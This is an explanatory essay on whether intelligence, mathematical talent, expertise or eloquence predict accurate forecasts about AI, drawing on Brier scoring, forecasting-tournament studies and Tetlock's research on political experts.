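# Do mathematical brilliance and eloquence predict accurate forecasts about AI?

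## How to test whether a trait predicts good forecasts

Decisions about artificial intelligence (AI) depend on forecasts of how fast the technology will improve, which jobs it will change, and how likely it is to cause serious harm. Most people who make those decisions cannot check the reasoning behind a forecast, so they often judge the forecaster instead. A government minister might hear from two clever, articulate advisers, one who expects AI systems to do most office work within five years and another who thinks this unlikely within twenty. The minister has to plan schools and tax revenue around one of these views or a mixture of them. A voter choosing between parties that hold the two views has much the same problem.

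The minister could favour the better mathematician, on the theory that someone who reasons well about hard abstract problems will reason well about this one. She could also favour the more eloquent adviser, the one who knows more about AI, or the one whose earlier forecasts were more accurate. The same person often has several of these qualities, which makes it easy to credit the wrong one for accurate forecasts. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, separate expertise, which people acquire through experience and training, from intelligence, which is closer to pure reasoning ability. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, also distinguish expertise from forecasting skill, noting that a CV is enough to identify an expert, while a skilled forecaster is someone who has done well when their forecasts were scored.

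We can test empirically whether mathematicians, good speakers or AI specialists forecast better than other people. The test requires a measure of forecast accuracy and a measure of how strongly each trait correlates with it.

### Scoring a forecast

Most researchers now measure the accuracy of forecasts with a score from Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, an article from the US Weather Bureau. The forecaster gives a probability to every possible outcome. Afterwards the scorer assigns 1 to the outcome that occurred and 0 to each of the others, subtracts these values from the probabilities, squares the differences and adds them up. The result ranges from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete certainty in an outcome that did not happen.

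Suppose an adviser gives a 75% probability that an AI system will pass a certain medical examination by the end of next year, and therefore 25% that none will. If a system passes, the forecast was off by 0.25 on each outcome, and the Brier score is 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. If none passes, the forecast was off by 0.75 on each, and the score is 0.75² + 0.75² = 1.125. Someone who says 50% gets 0.5 either way. (Some writers count only one of the two outcomes, which halves all these figures, so scores from different studies are not always on the same scale.)

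Because the errors are squared, a forecaster gets the best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability she actually holds, whatever it is. If the adviser believes 75% and says 75%, her expected score is 0.75 × 0.125 + 0.25 × 1.125 = 0.375. If she says 100% to sound decisive, she expects to score 0 three times in four and 2 the fourth time, an average of 0.5. She would get the same score by saying 50% and knowing nothing. Brier wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is fooling nobody but himself.

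An average Brier score combines two abilities, calibration and discrimination. Forecasters are well calibrated if about 70% of the things they call 70% likely happen, and likewise for other probabilities. They discriminate well if they give higher probabilities to the things that happen than to those that don't. Brier's own example shows why calibration is not enough. He took ten real rain forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.42, without any idea which days would be wet. The actual forecasts scored a better 0.19. Bröcker (2008) remarks in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that calibrated forecasts are not difficult to produce if nobody requires them to be informative.

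Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, set out the arithmetic that connects the two:

average Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination

Uncertainty here is a property of the questions. It is the score of someone who knows only how often each outcome occurs overall, which is 0.42 in the rain example. The real forecasters beat this baseline by 0.23, so their discrimination outweighed their miscalibration by that amount.

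A forecaster can also be able to discriminate but be poorly calibrated. In a longer series of 85 rain forecasts that Brier tabulated, rain fell only about half the time when the forecasters gave it a chance of 80% or more, and 7% of the time when they gave it less than 20%. They could tell wet periods from dry ones but were far too confident of rain. This fault is the better one to have because it can be corrected. Zhu and Ebert, writing for weather services, note that a statistical adjustment can in principle always repair calibration but cannot add discrimination. A minister with a long enough record of an overconfident adviser's forecasts could learn to lower the adviser's numbers. If an adviser says 30% to everything, no adjustment to that number would help her tell likely events from unlikely ones.

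Scores also depend on the questions. Someone who predicts dry weather in a desert every day will get a very good Brier score without any skill, and someone who answers hard questions about AI may look worse than someone who answers only easy ones. Tournament researchers therefore usually compare people on the same questions. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe one common version of this method. Researchers subtract the average score of all forecasters on a question from the individual's score, then divide by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are.

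### Reading a correlation

A researcher who has forecasters' accuracy scores can measure how closely a trait is related to them, usually with a correlation. This is a number from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that the trait predicts accuracy perfectly. When the researcher measures the trait before the performance, the correlation is called the trait's predictive validity.

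Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance explained, which is the share of the differences in people's accuracy that goes along with differences in the trait. A correlation of 0.2 explains 4%, and a correlation of 0.5 explains 25%. These percentages are hard to apply to the minister's problem of picking the better of two people. If both the trait and accuracy follow a bell curve, the correlation also determines how often the person with more of the trait is the more accurate of the two.

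| Correlation | Variance explained | How often the higher scorer on the trait is the better forecaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 56% |
| 0.28 | 8% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 67% |
| 0.75 | 56% | 77% |

A trait with a correlation of 0.2 is therefore somewhat useful, particularly to an organisation choosing hundreds of forecasters, but only slightly better than a coin toss for choosing between two. Correlations of this size are typical. Atanasov and Himmelstein collected 89 correlations between accuracy and possible signs of skill from 16 papers, and the median size was 0.23. Excluding signs that were themselves measures of accuracy, the median was 0.20. Correlations between accuracy on one set of questions and accuracy on another reached 0.75, though some were much lower. The studies had quite different designs, so the medians are only a rough guide.

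Personnel psychologists have spent decades on a similar question, how well tests predict performance at work. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that in 1998 the standard estimate of the correlation between job performance and general cognitive ability (what different mental tests measure in common) was 0.51. The same group's re-analysis in 2022 put it at 0.31, and an update has since lowered it to 0.23. Tests of job-specific knowledge had a correlation of 0.40. In general, the measures closest to the work itself predicted performance better than measures of broad traits did. These numbers do not carry over to forecasting, which is not an ordinary job, but the pattern gives some reason to expect that people's past forecasts will predict the accuracy of their future ones better than brilliance at something else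 will.

Much of that fall from 0.51 came from a dispute over range restriction, the weakening of a correlation when everyone in the study already scores high on the trait. Range restriction matters a great deal for AI forecasts because the people who make them in public are seldom a random sample of the population.

Suppose, for illustration, that the correlation between mathematical ability and forecasting accuracy among all adults is 0.5. Ability then accounts for 0.25 of the variance in accuracy, and everything else, such as effort, knowledge, temperament and luck, accounts for 0.75. Now suppose a narrower group, perhaps people with doctorates in mathematics and physics, has half the spread in mathematical ability. Variance is proportional to the square of the spread, so the part due to ability falls to a quarter of 0.25, or 0.0625, while the rest stays at 0.75. Ability now accounts for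 0.0625 out of 0.8125, or about 8% of the variance, and the correlation is the square root of that, about 0.28. Revelle's *Correct correlations for restriction of range* gives the standard formula for calculating the wide group's correlation from the narrow group's, and it turns 0.28 back into 0.5.

The right figure depends on the choice. If the minister is choosing between a physicist and a person picked at random, the figure for the whole population applies. If both her advisers are physicists, the smaller figure for physicists applies. It is a mistake to conclude that mathematical ability is useless for forecasting because a study of only eminent scientists found hardly any link between brilliance and accuracy. It is also a mistake to use a correlation from the general public to rank two professors. Eloquence probably has the same problem, since inarticulate people rarely brief ministers.

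The correction is also easy to misuse. It assumes that the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter throughout, and it requires knowing how much narrower the group is. Sackett and colleagues found that earlier researchers had taken large corrections from studies of job applicants and applied them to studies of existing employees, where the restriction was usually small. This inflated the estimates for years. They advise against making a correction without a sound basis for its size, which seems like good advice for anyone tempted to argue that the true effect of genius must be much larger than the data show.

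### Forecasts that bear on a decision

A person's forecasts can be accurate and still be of no use to a minister. For policy, a forecast needs a date, because a claim that something will happen "eventually" can never be proved false and doesn't help anyone decide when to prepare. It needs a probability, because a 5% risk and a 60% risk justify different precautions. It also has to be relevant to a decision. For example, the number of people the tax office should hire and train depends partly on how likely it is that AI systems will be able to handle most of its calls by the end of 2029. A forecast of whether a particular company will have the highest score on a particular test next March is much easier to check, but may not affect anything the government does.

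Often the forecast needs a condition too, because ministers want to know what will happen if they act. An adviser might say that the probability of a major AI-assisted cyberattack by 2030 is 10% if the government requires licences for the most powerful AI models, and 20% if it does not. At most one of these conditional forecasts can be scored. If the government decides against licences, the 10% forecast has to be discarded because there is no outcome to compare it with. The 20% forecast can still get a Brier score, but the minister needed the difference between the two probabilities, which cannot be observed. A rival who also said 20% without licences, but thought licences would make attacks more likely, would get the same score.

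Even when the condition occurs, an accurate conditional forecast can mislead readers about a policy's effect. Governments may introduce licences mainly after an alarming incident, when attacks are already becoming more common. A forecaster who foresaw this could rightly give attacks a higher probability with licences than without them, even though licences reduce the danger. A minister who read the forecast as an estimate of the licences' effect would wrongly conclude that they make attacks more likely.

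When outcomes arrive late or never, researchers can score each person by the squared distance between their forecast and the group's consensus, as a partial substitute for measuring accuracy. The theory is that the consensus is usually closer to the truth than most individuals are. Atanasov and Himmelstein report a study of 175 forecasters and 11 events in which these scores on one set of questions correlated at 0.44 with actual accuracy on another set. That correlation is respectable, but the method assumes that the crowd has no shared bias. If nearly everyone is wrong in the same direction, the lone person who is right gets the worst score. This is a drawback for forecasts about AI, where the important disagreements are often between a minority and everyone else.

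### Where skilled judgement can develop

Scores show who has been accurate, but it also matters whether a field allows anyone to become accurate through experience. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, argues that skilled intuition develops only if the environment is regular enough to contain valid cues about what will happen, and the person has had enough practice, with rapid and clear feedback, to learn those cues. Kahneman, who spent much of his career demonstrating errors of judgement, and Klein, who studied the successes of firefighters and other professionals, had expected to disagree about this but mostly agreed.

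A fire commander meets both conditions. Buildings show signs before they collapse, and a commander who misreads them finds out quickly. A trader picking individual stocks lacks such signs, because the price already reflects any useful public information. Kahneman and Klein group long-term political forecasting with stock picking because the outcomes of both are almost unpredictable.

AI questions differ in how much feedback they give forecasters. Questions about next year's test scores, or the price of a given amount of computing, come with long series of past data and are answered within months, so a person can make many such forecasts and learn from the errors. There are no similar past cases for judging whether AI will cause mass unemployment by 2045, or a catastrophe. The answer may come after the forecaster has retired, and people may change the outcome by taking precautions because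 of the forecast. Kahneman and Klein describe the feedback on long-term professional judgements as "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous", and that description fits these forecasts too.

The two conditions cast doubt on the idea that years of thinking about AI's distant future must have trained someone's instincts about it, but they don't make long-range forecasts about AI worthless. Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, and they accept that statistical methods can sometimes find weak regularities that people miss. Their verdict on political forecasting also concerned long-range forecasts. The Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, later found that some people forecast world politics consistently better than others over weeks and months.

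Kahneman and Klein cite a review by the psychologist James Shanteau that lists mathematicians, physicists and chess masters among the professions with real expertise, and stockbrokers and intelligence analysts among those whose experienced members did poorly. But even within one profession, skill tends to vary by task. Auditors who are good with hard figures such as accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting fraud. Mathematicians get excellent feedback on proofs, which trains their judgement about proofs. That training may or may not help them predict when companies will automate office work, and neither they nor their audience can easily see where their skill stops.

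Confidence does not show where a person's expertise ends either. Kahneman and Klein argue that people feel sure of a judgement largely because the information behind it is consistent, and that weak evidence can be very consistent if it is repetitive. They add that people then present such judgements too assertively, and that listeners are likely to trust them too much.

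## Intelligence tests and accuracy in forecasting tournaments

Researchers in several forecasting tournaments have given participants intelligence tests before they made their forecasts, and the higher scorers were usually more accurate. Their advantage was modest in the best-known tournament but large in some newer studies. This difference probably has more to do with who took part and what they had to predict than with intelligence itself.

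### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, launched a tournament in forecasting world events. Five university research groups competed to make the most accurate predictions, and the Good Judgment Project, at the University of Pennsylvania, won two years in a row. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied the project's forecasters from those two years. Their data include more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events.

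IARPA chose the questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device in the first three months of 2012 and whether the rating agency Moody's would downgrade Greece's debt in the autumn of 2011. Questions stayed open for 109 days on average, and forecasters could change their probabilities as often as they liked until the questions closed. Everyone who answered enough questions was paid the same amount regardless of accuracy, so the only reward for accuracy was a place on the leaderboard.

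The forecasters came from professional societies, research centres, alumni associations and science blogs. All had at least a bachelor's degree, and 64% had some postgraduate training. Before starting, each spent about two hours on tests of reasoning and political knowledge. Their average Brier score was 0.30, compared with 0.53 for someone who gave every possible outcome the same probability.

Some forecasters were consistently more accurate than others, which has to be true if any trait is to predict accuracy. Mellers and colleagues picked the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed, when people had answered only about 15 each. Over the rest of the two years, the groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart in accuracy on average.

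The main test of ability was a short version of Raven's matrices, twelve visual puzzles in which the test-taker works out which shape completes a pattern. Psychologists use it to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to find patterns and solve unfamiliar problems. The forecasters also took two cognitive reflection tests, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. In one question, the test-taker must decide whether "roses are flowers" follows from "all flowers have petals" and "roses have petals". It doesn't, even though roses are flowers. Three more questions, on everyday proportions and probabilities, measured numeracy.

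The table gives the correlation between forecasting error and each of these scores, as well as some other measures the researchers recorded. A negative correlation means that people who were higher on that measure tended to forecast more accurately.

| Quality or activity | Correlation with forecasting error |
| --- | --- |
| Raven's matrices | −0.23 |
| Cognitive reflection, original three questions | −0.15 |
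| Cognitive reflection, four newer questions | −0.14 |
| Numeracy | −0.09 |
| Political knowledge, tests in years 1 and 2 | −0.18 and −0.20 |
| Self-reported open-mindedness | −0.10 |
| Training in probabilistic reasoning | −0.17 |
| Working in a team | −0.30 |
| Time spent on a question before forecasting | −0.30 |
| Number of forecasts per question (updating) | −0.49 |

Mellers and colleagues combined the reasoning tests into one score, which had a correlation of −0.22 with forecasting error. A combined score for political knowledge had the same correlation, so knowing about world affairs predicted accuracy about as well as reasoning ability did. People who did well on Raven's matrices were hardly more likely than others to know a lot about politics, which means the two scores provided largely separate information.

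A correlation of 0.22 gives an able person a real but limited advantage. A forecaster two standard deviations above average in ability would be in about the top 2% of this group. If ability and accuracy follow bell curves, we should expect her accuracy to be 2 × 0.22 = 0.44 standard deviations above average. But accuracy also varies for reasons unrelated to ability, and the variance left over is 1 − 0.22², or about 0.95. When we compare two people, this variance counts twice, so the gap between them has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.95), or about 1.38. Her expected lead is 0.44 / 1.38 = 0.32 standard deviations of that gap, so she would beat a forecaster of average ability about 62.5% of the time.

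The average forecaster would still win more than a third of these contests. Even someone three standard deviations above average, roughly one person in 700, would lose to the average forecaster almost a third of the time. These figures are for the whole tournament, in which people answered 121 questions on average. On any single question, the odds would be closer to even.

The figure for numeracy is almost no evidence against the idea that people who are good with numbers make good forecasters. The test had three questions, which 93%, 92% and 86% of forecasters answered correctly. A test this easy cannot rank people, and a wrong answer may show carelessness more than lack of skill. The test's reliability, which measures how consistently the people who do better on one question also do better on the others, was 0.11 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The correlation could therefore hardly have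 exceeded 0.33 (the square root of 0.11), even if true numeracy had determined accuracy completely. Even a better numeracy test would have measured skill with everyday numbers, which is very different from skill in research mathematics.

The forecasters were also unusually able, so range restriction probably weakened all the correlations with ability. They averaged 8.56 out of 12 on Raven's matrices, compared with 7.07 for a random sample of first-year students at the University of Toronto. On the original three cognitive reflection questions they averaged 2.10, close to the 2.18 averaged by students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). A study of the general public might well have found a stronger link between ability and accuracy. It is hard to tell how much stronger, because range restriction depends on the spread of scores, not their level. The forecasters' scores on Raven's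 matrices ranged from 0 to 12, so the group was less uniform than the comparison with MIT suggests.

People's behavior during the tournament predicted their accuracy better than their test scores did. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams of about 15, which discussed the questions online. The correlation of −0.30 for teamwork corresponds to an improvement of about 0.6 standard deviations if half the forecasters worked in teams. That is more than the 0.44 we would expect for someone two standard deviations above average in ability. Because the assignment was random, we can also be fairly confident that teamwork caused the improvement, whereas a correlation with intelligence test scores doesn't show that intelligence caused greater accuracy. Some of the improvement presumably came from shared information, though, since team members sent each other news articles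 and argued about the evidence.

Updating had the strongest correlation with accuracy, partly because someone who comes back to a question has newer information. When Mellers and colleagues analysed only each person's first forecast on a question, the effect of updating disappeared, while ability and political knowledge still predicted accuracy. More able forecasters tended to update more often, which accounted for part of their advantage in the full data. It isn't clear why they updated more, but they may have enjoyed the tournament more and so put in more work.

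The researchers also checked whether ability mattered less as people gained practice. Psychologists disagree about this in fields such as chess. Some think the best players need exceptional intelligence, while others think that only practice matters above a fairly high threshold of intelligence. In the tournament, the correlation between Raven's scores and error weakened from −0.22 on the first 50 questions to −0.10 on the last 50, a change unlikely to be due to chance. Comparing the first and last 30 or 40 questions gave similar results. This fits the view that practice reduces the advantage of ability, but the correlation could also have weakened because the later questions were about different events or because the less able forecasters learned from their teammates.

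If practice was the reason, it depended on feedback. The forecasters saw new Brier scores every time a question closed, but people who forecast the effects of AI in 2045 will wait a long time for theirs. Ability could therefore matter more for long-range forecasts about AI than it did by the end of this tournament. It could also matter less, if those questions are so unpredictable that nobody's reasoning helps much. Results from questions that close within months cannot show which is true.

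### Test scores and past performance

IARPA ran a second tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, in 2018 and 2019. Three research groups competed to find good ways of combining human judgement with computer models. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, used one group's data to compare two ways of identifying good forecasters: testing them in advance and waiting to see how accurate their forecasts are.

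In the competition's first season, 326 unpaid volunteers forecast 188 political and economic questions. In the second, 547 paid workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, forecast 398 questions. Only 11% of these workers had a bachelor's degree, which the Good Judgment Project required of all its participants.

Among the volunteers, a combined intelligence score correlated with accuracy at 0.20 to 0.22, depending on how accuracy was measured, which is almost exactly what the Good Judgment Project found. The numeracy result was more informative this time because the Berlin Numeracy Test, which has four questions on statistics and probability, separated people much better (its reliability was 0.70). Scores on it correlated with accuracy at about 0.15 among the volunteers and between 0.23 and 0.28 among the paid workers. Scores on a test of completing number sequences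 correlated with accuracy at 0.30 among the paid workers. Being good with numbers seems to go with better forecasting, and the −0.09 from the earlier tournament probably understated the relationship.

Intelligence, thinking style, political knowledge, age, education and other traits together explained 14% of the variance between forecasters in the first season and 11% in the second. Among the volunteers, education accounted for 44% of what the traits explained and intelligence for only 21%, or about 3% of the total variance. Among the paid workers, intelligence accounted for more than half of what the traits explained, or about 6% of the total variance, and education for essentially none. The researchers attribute education's lack of effect in this group to how few of the paid workers had degrees.

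They then repeated the analysis as questions resolved, each time predicting accuracy on later questions from traits and past performance. Before any questions had resolved, they could use only the traits. By the time 20 had resolved, past performance was more useful than the traits in both seasons. Once 80 had resolved in the first season, the best version of the model explained 57% of the variance in accuracy between forecasters. That version adjusted past accuracy for how hard each question was, how well it separated good forecasters from bad ones, and how close to the deadline people had answered. A version with a simpler average of past accuracy explained 34%.

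The threshold of 20 questions refers to questions that had resolved in the tournament. By then the volunteers had made 36 forecasts each on average, counting revisions, and the paid workers only 9. "Past performance" also included how active people had been. Until about 40 questions had resolved, the number of forecasts a volunteer had made predicted future accuracy better than the accuracy of those forecasts did. Among the paid workers, whose activity varied less, past accuracy was the better predictor from the start.

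Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu also tested their predictions on 64 held-back questions from the first season. Predictions from the traits alone correlated at 0.22 with accuracy on these questions. Predictions from the best measure of past performance alone correlated at 0.41, and adding the traits gave 0.39. Knowing someone's intelligence or education did not help once they had a good measure of that person's past forecasting.

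The traits were much more useful for combining many people's forecasts. A simple average of the crowd's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.271. Giving more weight to people with promising traits improved this to 0.239, and giving more weight to people with good past performance improved it to 0.238. Even a weak guide to skill can be valuable in a large group because mistakes in judging individuals partly cancel out, which they can't do when a minister has to choose between two advisers. A government running its own panel of several hundred people to make forecasts about AI could reasonably weight them by test scores until it had results.

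Atanasov and Himmelstein reached a similar conclusion in another analysis of the Good Judgment Project. They studied 515 forecasters who worked alone over four years, and combined four reasoning tests into a measure of fluid intelligence. Its correlation with error was −0.27, a little stronger than in the first two years' data. Two short, freely available tests predicted accuracy just as well as the full set. Accuracy had almost no correlation with having a postgraduate degree (0.01) or with forecasters' ratings of their own expertise (0.00).

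They then put their measures into a statistical model that drops any measure that adds too little. Even before they included past accuracy, fluid intelligence kept only a tiny weight. Most of the weight went to how close people's first forecasts were to the consensus, how confident those forecasts were, and how people updated them. When they included past accuracy, the weight on intelligence fell to zero. Intelligence may well be one reason why some people start near the right answer and update sensibly, but an intelligence test adds very little for someone who can already see how a person forecasts.

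### A one-hour test of forecasting ability

Tournaments take months, and many organisations need to choose forecasters sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Philip Tetlock of the Good Judgment Project, has developed a test that takes about an hour. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* (2025), which presents the test, reports that scores explain 75% of the variance in people's accuracy about a wide range of events. That equals a correlation of about 0.87, far higher than any in the two tournaments.

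This is partly because the test includes real forecasting questions alongside reasoning tasks, so it measures accuracy directly as well as ability. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a newsletter article by a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, describes an earlier version that explained more than 60% of the variance as a whole, and about 40% with the reasoning tasks alone. Even 40% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.63, nearly three times the figure for reasoning ability in the Good Judgment Project's first two years.

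Some of the reasoning tasks are familiar, such as completing patterns. Others are closer to what forecasters do. In one, called *Denominator Neglect* in the project's documentation, people choose between lotteries of gold and silver coins. Someone might prefer a lottery with 9 gold coins in 100 to one with 1 in 10 because 9 is more than 1, even though the second gives a better chance of gold. Another involves Bayesian reasoning, which means revising a probability by the right amount when new evidence arrives.

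*How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) used a well-known problem of this kind. Suppose 1% of the 40-year-old women who attend routine screening have breast cancer. A mammogram is positive for 80% of the women who have it and 9.6% of those who do not. The task is to work out how likely a woman who tests positive is to have cancer. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, while about 95 of the 990 women without cancer also test positive. Her chance is therefore 8 out of 103, or just under 8%. People who answer 80% have ignored the base rate, which is how common the disease is among the women screened.

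It is easy to make the same mistake about AI by assuming that companies will soon widely adopt a new product because its demonstration was impressive. A forecaster who is sensitive to base rates would ask what proportion of earlier products with equally impressive demonstrations were in wide use two years later. She would start from that proportion before considering what is special about this product.

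*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that base-rate sensitivity and Bayesian reasoning predict accuracy after controlling for traditional measures of general intelligence. If two people score equally well on a test like Raven's matrices, the one who handles base rates better will tend to forecast more accurately. This may help explain how someone can be brilliant and still forecast badly. People can also learn some of the skill. Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project who had training in probabilistic reasoning, which included looking for comparable past cases, were more accurate than those who had none.

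The Good Judgment Project gave the name "superforecasters" to the 2% of forecasters who did best each year. In two surveys, Mellers and colleagues gave superforecasters, ordinary forecasters and undergraduates a set of problems about probability and evidence, and the superforecasters did as well as the others or better. They had worked together in elite teams, so experience may partly explain their results. As a group, superforecasters also had higher fluid intelligence than the average forecaster. But they came from fields including law, pharmacy, photography, venture capital, computer science and mathematics, and only some had training in probability or statistics.

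*Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reports a strong link between reasoning tests and forecasting accuracy in two studies from the same project. In the first, 170 people recruited on Facebook took about 100 minutes of reasoning tests and forecast 15 questions. Their average test score correlated −0.70 with their forecasting error. In the second, 1,194 people forecast 36 questions, and the correlation was about −0.67. If we repeat the earlier calculation with 0.67 in place of 0.22, someone two standard deviations above average in ability beats an average person about 90% of the time, instead of 62.5%.

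Several differences between these studies and the tournaments probably contributed. The Good Judgment Project accepted only graduates, and people had to be keen enough to stay for two years, whereas a Facebook sample is likely to include more people who find such tasks difficult or don't try very hard. A battery of 20 test scores is also a more reliable measure than a few short tests. The researchers also gave everyone the same questions, which removed much of the noise from volunteers choosing what to answer and when.

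The forecasting was also different, because people in these studies only had to predict the later values of numbers that change over time, on topics from economics to entertainment. They gave a range of estimates, with larger penalties for estimates that were far out, and did not have to judge the probability of a single event. This suits people who are careful with numbers and good at extending patterns, and one of the tests in the battery also involved time series. It is less like judging whether a president will resign or whether a government will regulate AI, and the correlation on questions like those might well be lower, even among the general public.

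The tests are also better at finding weak forecasters than at telling good ones apart. Merkle and colleagues calculated how much information each test gives about people at different levels of ability, and most gave more about those below average. Scores on the coin lotteries alone, which take two or three minutes, had a correlation of more than 0.5 with accuracy. Someone who keeps choosing a 9 in 100 chance over a 1 in 10 chance is likely to struggle with forecasting, but people who never make this mistake could be anything from competent to excellent.

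The newsletter article likewise notes that the earlier version of the full test was better at identifying the worst forecasters than the elite ones. In the latest results, the top 20% of test-takers forecast about as accurately as superforecasters. But only two thirds of the superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile on the test, so an organisation that hired only from the top quarter would have turned away the other third. Nearly everyone who advises a government on AI would presumably do well on these tasks, so the scores would be much less useful for deciding which of them to believe.

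### Job performance, life expectancy and mathematical talent

Some of the most-cited evidence for the importance of intelligence concerns job performance rather than forecasting. The psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter reviewed 85 years of research on hiring and in 1998 estimated a correlation of 0.51 between intelligence and job performance, which Sackett and colleagues later lowered. Critics of the lower figure, including In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth, replied that employers have usually screened their existing staff in some way, so leaving out the correction for range restriction would make the estimate too low.

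Neither figure measures how well intelligence predicts accurate forecasts, because most of these studies use supervisors' ratings to measure performance. A good rating can reflect how quickly someone learned the job, how hard she works or how well she gets on with colleagues. Few supervisors keep a record of their staff's predictions, and they may promote an employee before her confident forecasts turn out to be wrong.

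A study of life expectancy comes closer to forecasting. Chris Dawson, an economist at the University of Bath, used data on 3,946 people over 50 in England. Interviewers asked them repeatedly between 2002 and 2019 how likely they were to live to a certain age. Dolan (2025), in *People with higher intelligence make more accurate predictions about their lifespan*, reports that people's errors were nearly 20% smaller for each standard deviation increase in IQ. Those with lower scores were too optimistic in some cases and too pessimistic in others. Their answers also varied more from one interview to the next, which suggests that many were close to guessing.

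Dawson also compared people by genetic variants associated with IQ. People inherit these variants roughly at random, so the variants are less correlated with upbringing and wealth than test scores are. The variants also predicted accuracy, which supports the idea that intelligence itself improves people's estimates, although the method cannot rule out every other explanation.

Dawson scored these predictions against national life tables, not against whether each person reached the age in question. Someone who gave herself a low chance of reaching 85 because of a serious illness would count as wrong, even if she was right about her own prospects. Dawson controlled for health, which should reduce this problem, but the result still mainly shows that people with higher IQs are better at estimating a known statistic. That skill is useful to a forecaster and is much the same as attention to base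 rates, but many questions about AI have no equivalent of a life table.

None of this evidence is about exceptional talent, and the habit of trusting brilliant people may concern only the top 1% or higher. The best evidence that differences within the top 1% matter comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. Stanley gave children of about 12 or 13 the SAT, a university entrance test for people some four years older. The most gifted children would all have got nearly everything right on an ordinary school test, much as the Good Judgment Project's forecasters did on numeracy, but the SAT was hard enough to spread out their scores.

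Stanley's successors, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow, have followed these children for decades. Those who scored in the top quarter of the top 1% later earned more doctorates, published more scientific work and obtained more patents than those in the bottom quarter of the top 1%. This is strong evidence against the idea that ability stops mattering above some threshold. High early scores may also have helped children get better teaching and get into better universities, but this seems unlikely to explain all of the difference.

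That study measured achievement, which depends on ability in a different way from forecasting accuracy. A mathematician can choose problems that suit her and become famous for one idea after abandoning nine that didn't work, whereas every bad forecast worsens a forecaster's tournament score. To find out whether exceptional mathematical talent improves forecasts, researchers would need to give forecasters a test as demanding for adults as the SAT was for those children, and then score their predictions. The tests in the Good Judgment Project and the Hybrid Forecasting Competition were too easy to distinguish a great mathematician from a competent engineer.

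## Political experts, debaters and the accuracy of persuasive people

Ministers and voters hear an adviser speak or read her articles, but they rarely see her intelligence test scores. They tend to trust her if she explains her view clearly, answers objections quickly and sounds confident. Eloquence has no standard test comparable to Raven's matrices, so most of the evidence about it is indirect. Much of that evidence comes from research on people who argue or forecast for a living.

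### Tetlock's study of political experts

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who later helped to lead the Good Judgment Project, noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. He responded by collecting predictions specific enough to check, from a growing range of experts, and waiting to see which came true (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*.

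About 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists took part anonymously. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), count about 28,000 predictions, while Tschoegl and Armstrong's review of the book (2007) gives 82,361 forecasts. The second figure is about three times the first, probably because a typical question had three possible outcomes and the experts judged each one.

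In an example Collins gives in *Expert Political Judgment*, an expert divides ten points among three outcomes for economic growth, which could be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. An expert who gave them 2, 5 and 3 points was in effect forecasting probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%. If growth then came in at 2%, her Brier score would be 0.2² + 0.5² + 0.3² = 0.38. Random guessing, which Tetlock compared to a chimpanzee throwing darts, amounts to giving each outcome a third and would score 0.67.

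The average expert did slightly better than the chimpanzee and slightly worse than a simple rule that always predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models did better than any group of experts. In another post, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins notes that experts were no more accurate when they had more years of experience or were forecasting in their own field.

Gardner and Tetlock conclude that extra knowledge stops improving forecasts at about the level of an attentive reader of *The Economist*. Beyond that, they think doctorates, professorships and Nobel Prizes have almost no predictive value. This is consistent with the Good Judgment Project, where people who knew more about politics forecast somewhat better, because those forecasters were educated volunteers whose knowledge probably varied much more than that of professional analysts.

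Thinking style did separate the better experts from the worse ones. Tetlock borrowed two labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" apply the one big thing they know to every subject. "Foxes" know many smaller things, combine ideas from different sources and change their minds more readily. The foxes had better calibration and better discrimination. They beat chance and sometimes the simple rule, though not by much, while the hedgehogs did clearly worse than chance. The labels describe two ends of a scale, and the groups overlapped.

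Hedgehogs were also much more likely than foxes to call something certain or impossible. They kept adding support for their conclusions, and used "moreover" more than "however". Foxes said "maybe" and kept qualifying their points with "although" and "but". Most people would probably find hedgehogs easier to follow and more impressive.

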